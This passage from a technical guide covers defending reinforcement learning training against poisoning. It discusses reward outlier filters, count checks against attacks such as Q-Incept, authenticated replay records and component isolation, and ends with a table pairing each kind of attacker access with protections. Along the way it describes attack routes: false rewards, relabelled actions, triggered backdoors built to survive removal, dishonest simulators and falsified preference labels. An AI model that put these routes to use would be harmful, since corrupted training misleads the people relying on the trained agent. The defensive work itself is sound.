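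How much protection such a filter adds depends on how the honest rewards vary. If the rewards for an action cluster around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a false reward of 0 is 40 standard deviations from the mean and easy to catch. If honest rewards are 0 or 1 equally often, both values lie one standard deviation from the mean, so the filter can't reject either. If the honest reward is 1 once in 1,000 steps and 0 otherwise, the 1 lies about 32 standard deviations from the mean, so the filter would discard the rewards for the agent's successes.

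Counting how often each reward value occurs can reveal attacks that a filter misses. Q-Incept sets rewards to the highest or lowest value seen so far, so those exact values may become more common. The trainer should compare the counts with those from a trusted run in which the agent performs equally well, since an improving agent also earns high rewards more often. An attacker can avoid this check by using less extreme rewards, but this weakens the attack.

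### Protect the records and the training system

A reward check can't detect relabelling, which makes the stored action differ from the one the agent took. The program that carries out each action can keep its own log, and the learner can compare the stored action with that log before training on the record.

A stronger version protects the whole record. The program that collects the data uses a secret key to compute a short authentication code from the observation, action, reward and next observation. The learner recomputes the code each time it reads the record. An attacker who can edit the storage but doesn't have the key can't change a reward, relabel an action or insert a trigger without causing a mismatch. Numbering the records also exposes deletions and copies. These checks can't detect data that were false before the program computed the code.

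A dishonest simulator is an example of that problem. Checking a developer's digital signature confirms that nobody changed the simulator after its release, but not that the developer is honest. The trainer still needs the code inspection and comparisons described earlier to check that.

The trainer should also separate the parts of the training system so that each has only the access it needs. The simulator doesn't need permission to write to the replay buffer, and the storage system doesn't need the authentication key. Neither needs access to the range check. If malware may have controlled the learner, the safest response is to retrain on a clean machine with trusted data, because methods for removing a trigger from a trained agent can fail if the attacker designed the backdoor to survive them.

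The table lists these protections by the kind of access an attacker has. Defending against an attacker with several kinds of access requires the protections in every matching row.

| What the attacker can do | What a range limit does | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Send false feedback through an ordinary public channel | Almost nothing, because the values are already in range | Verify a sample of rewards and limit how much feedback one user can contribute |
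| Write any reward on a small, random share of steps | Limits the shift in each mean reward to the share of false rewards times U − L | Random audits, and trimming or filtering if the natural range is unknown |
| Write any reward in triggered states | Can stop the backdoor if the gap in continuation values exceeds U − L, though neural networks may still learn it | Recompute rewards from trusted states and actions, and test for backdoors |
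| Edit every reward in a log | Usually little, because in-range rewards can favour almost any policy | Authentication codes and verified rewards, or worst-case planning if the attacker makes only minimal changes |
| Change both rewards and actions between the agent and the environment | Little in most tasks, because the attacker no longer needs extreme rewards | Secure the link and compare the agent's commands with their results |
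| Edit stored observations, actions and rewards | Blocks oversized rewards but not relabelling | Authentication codes for whole records and a separate log of executed actions |
| Supply a dishonest simulator | Nothing if the simulator changes only how the world responds | Inspectable code and comparison with a second simulator |
| Falsify preference labels, prompts or answer keys | Nothing, because the resulting rewards are in range | Relabel a sample, solve some problems independently and check the full text of answers |
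| Control the training program | Nothing, because the attacker can switch the limit off | Isolation beforehand, and retraining on a clean machine afterwards |
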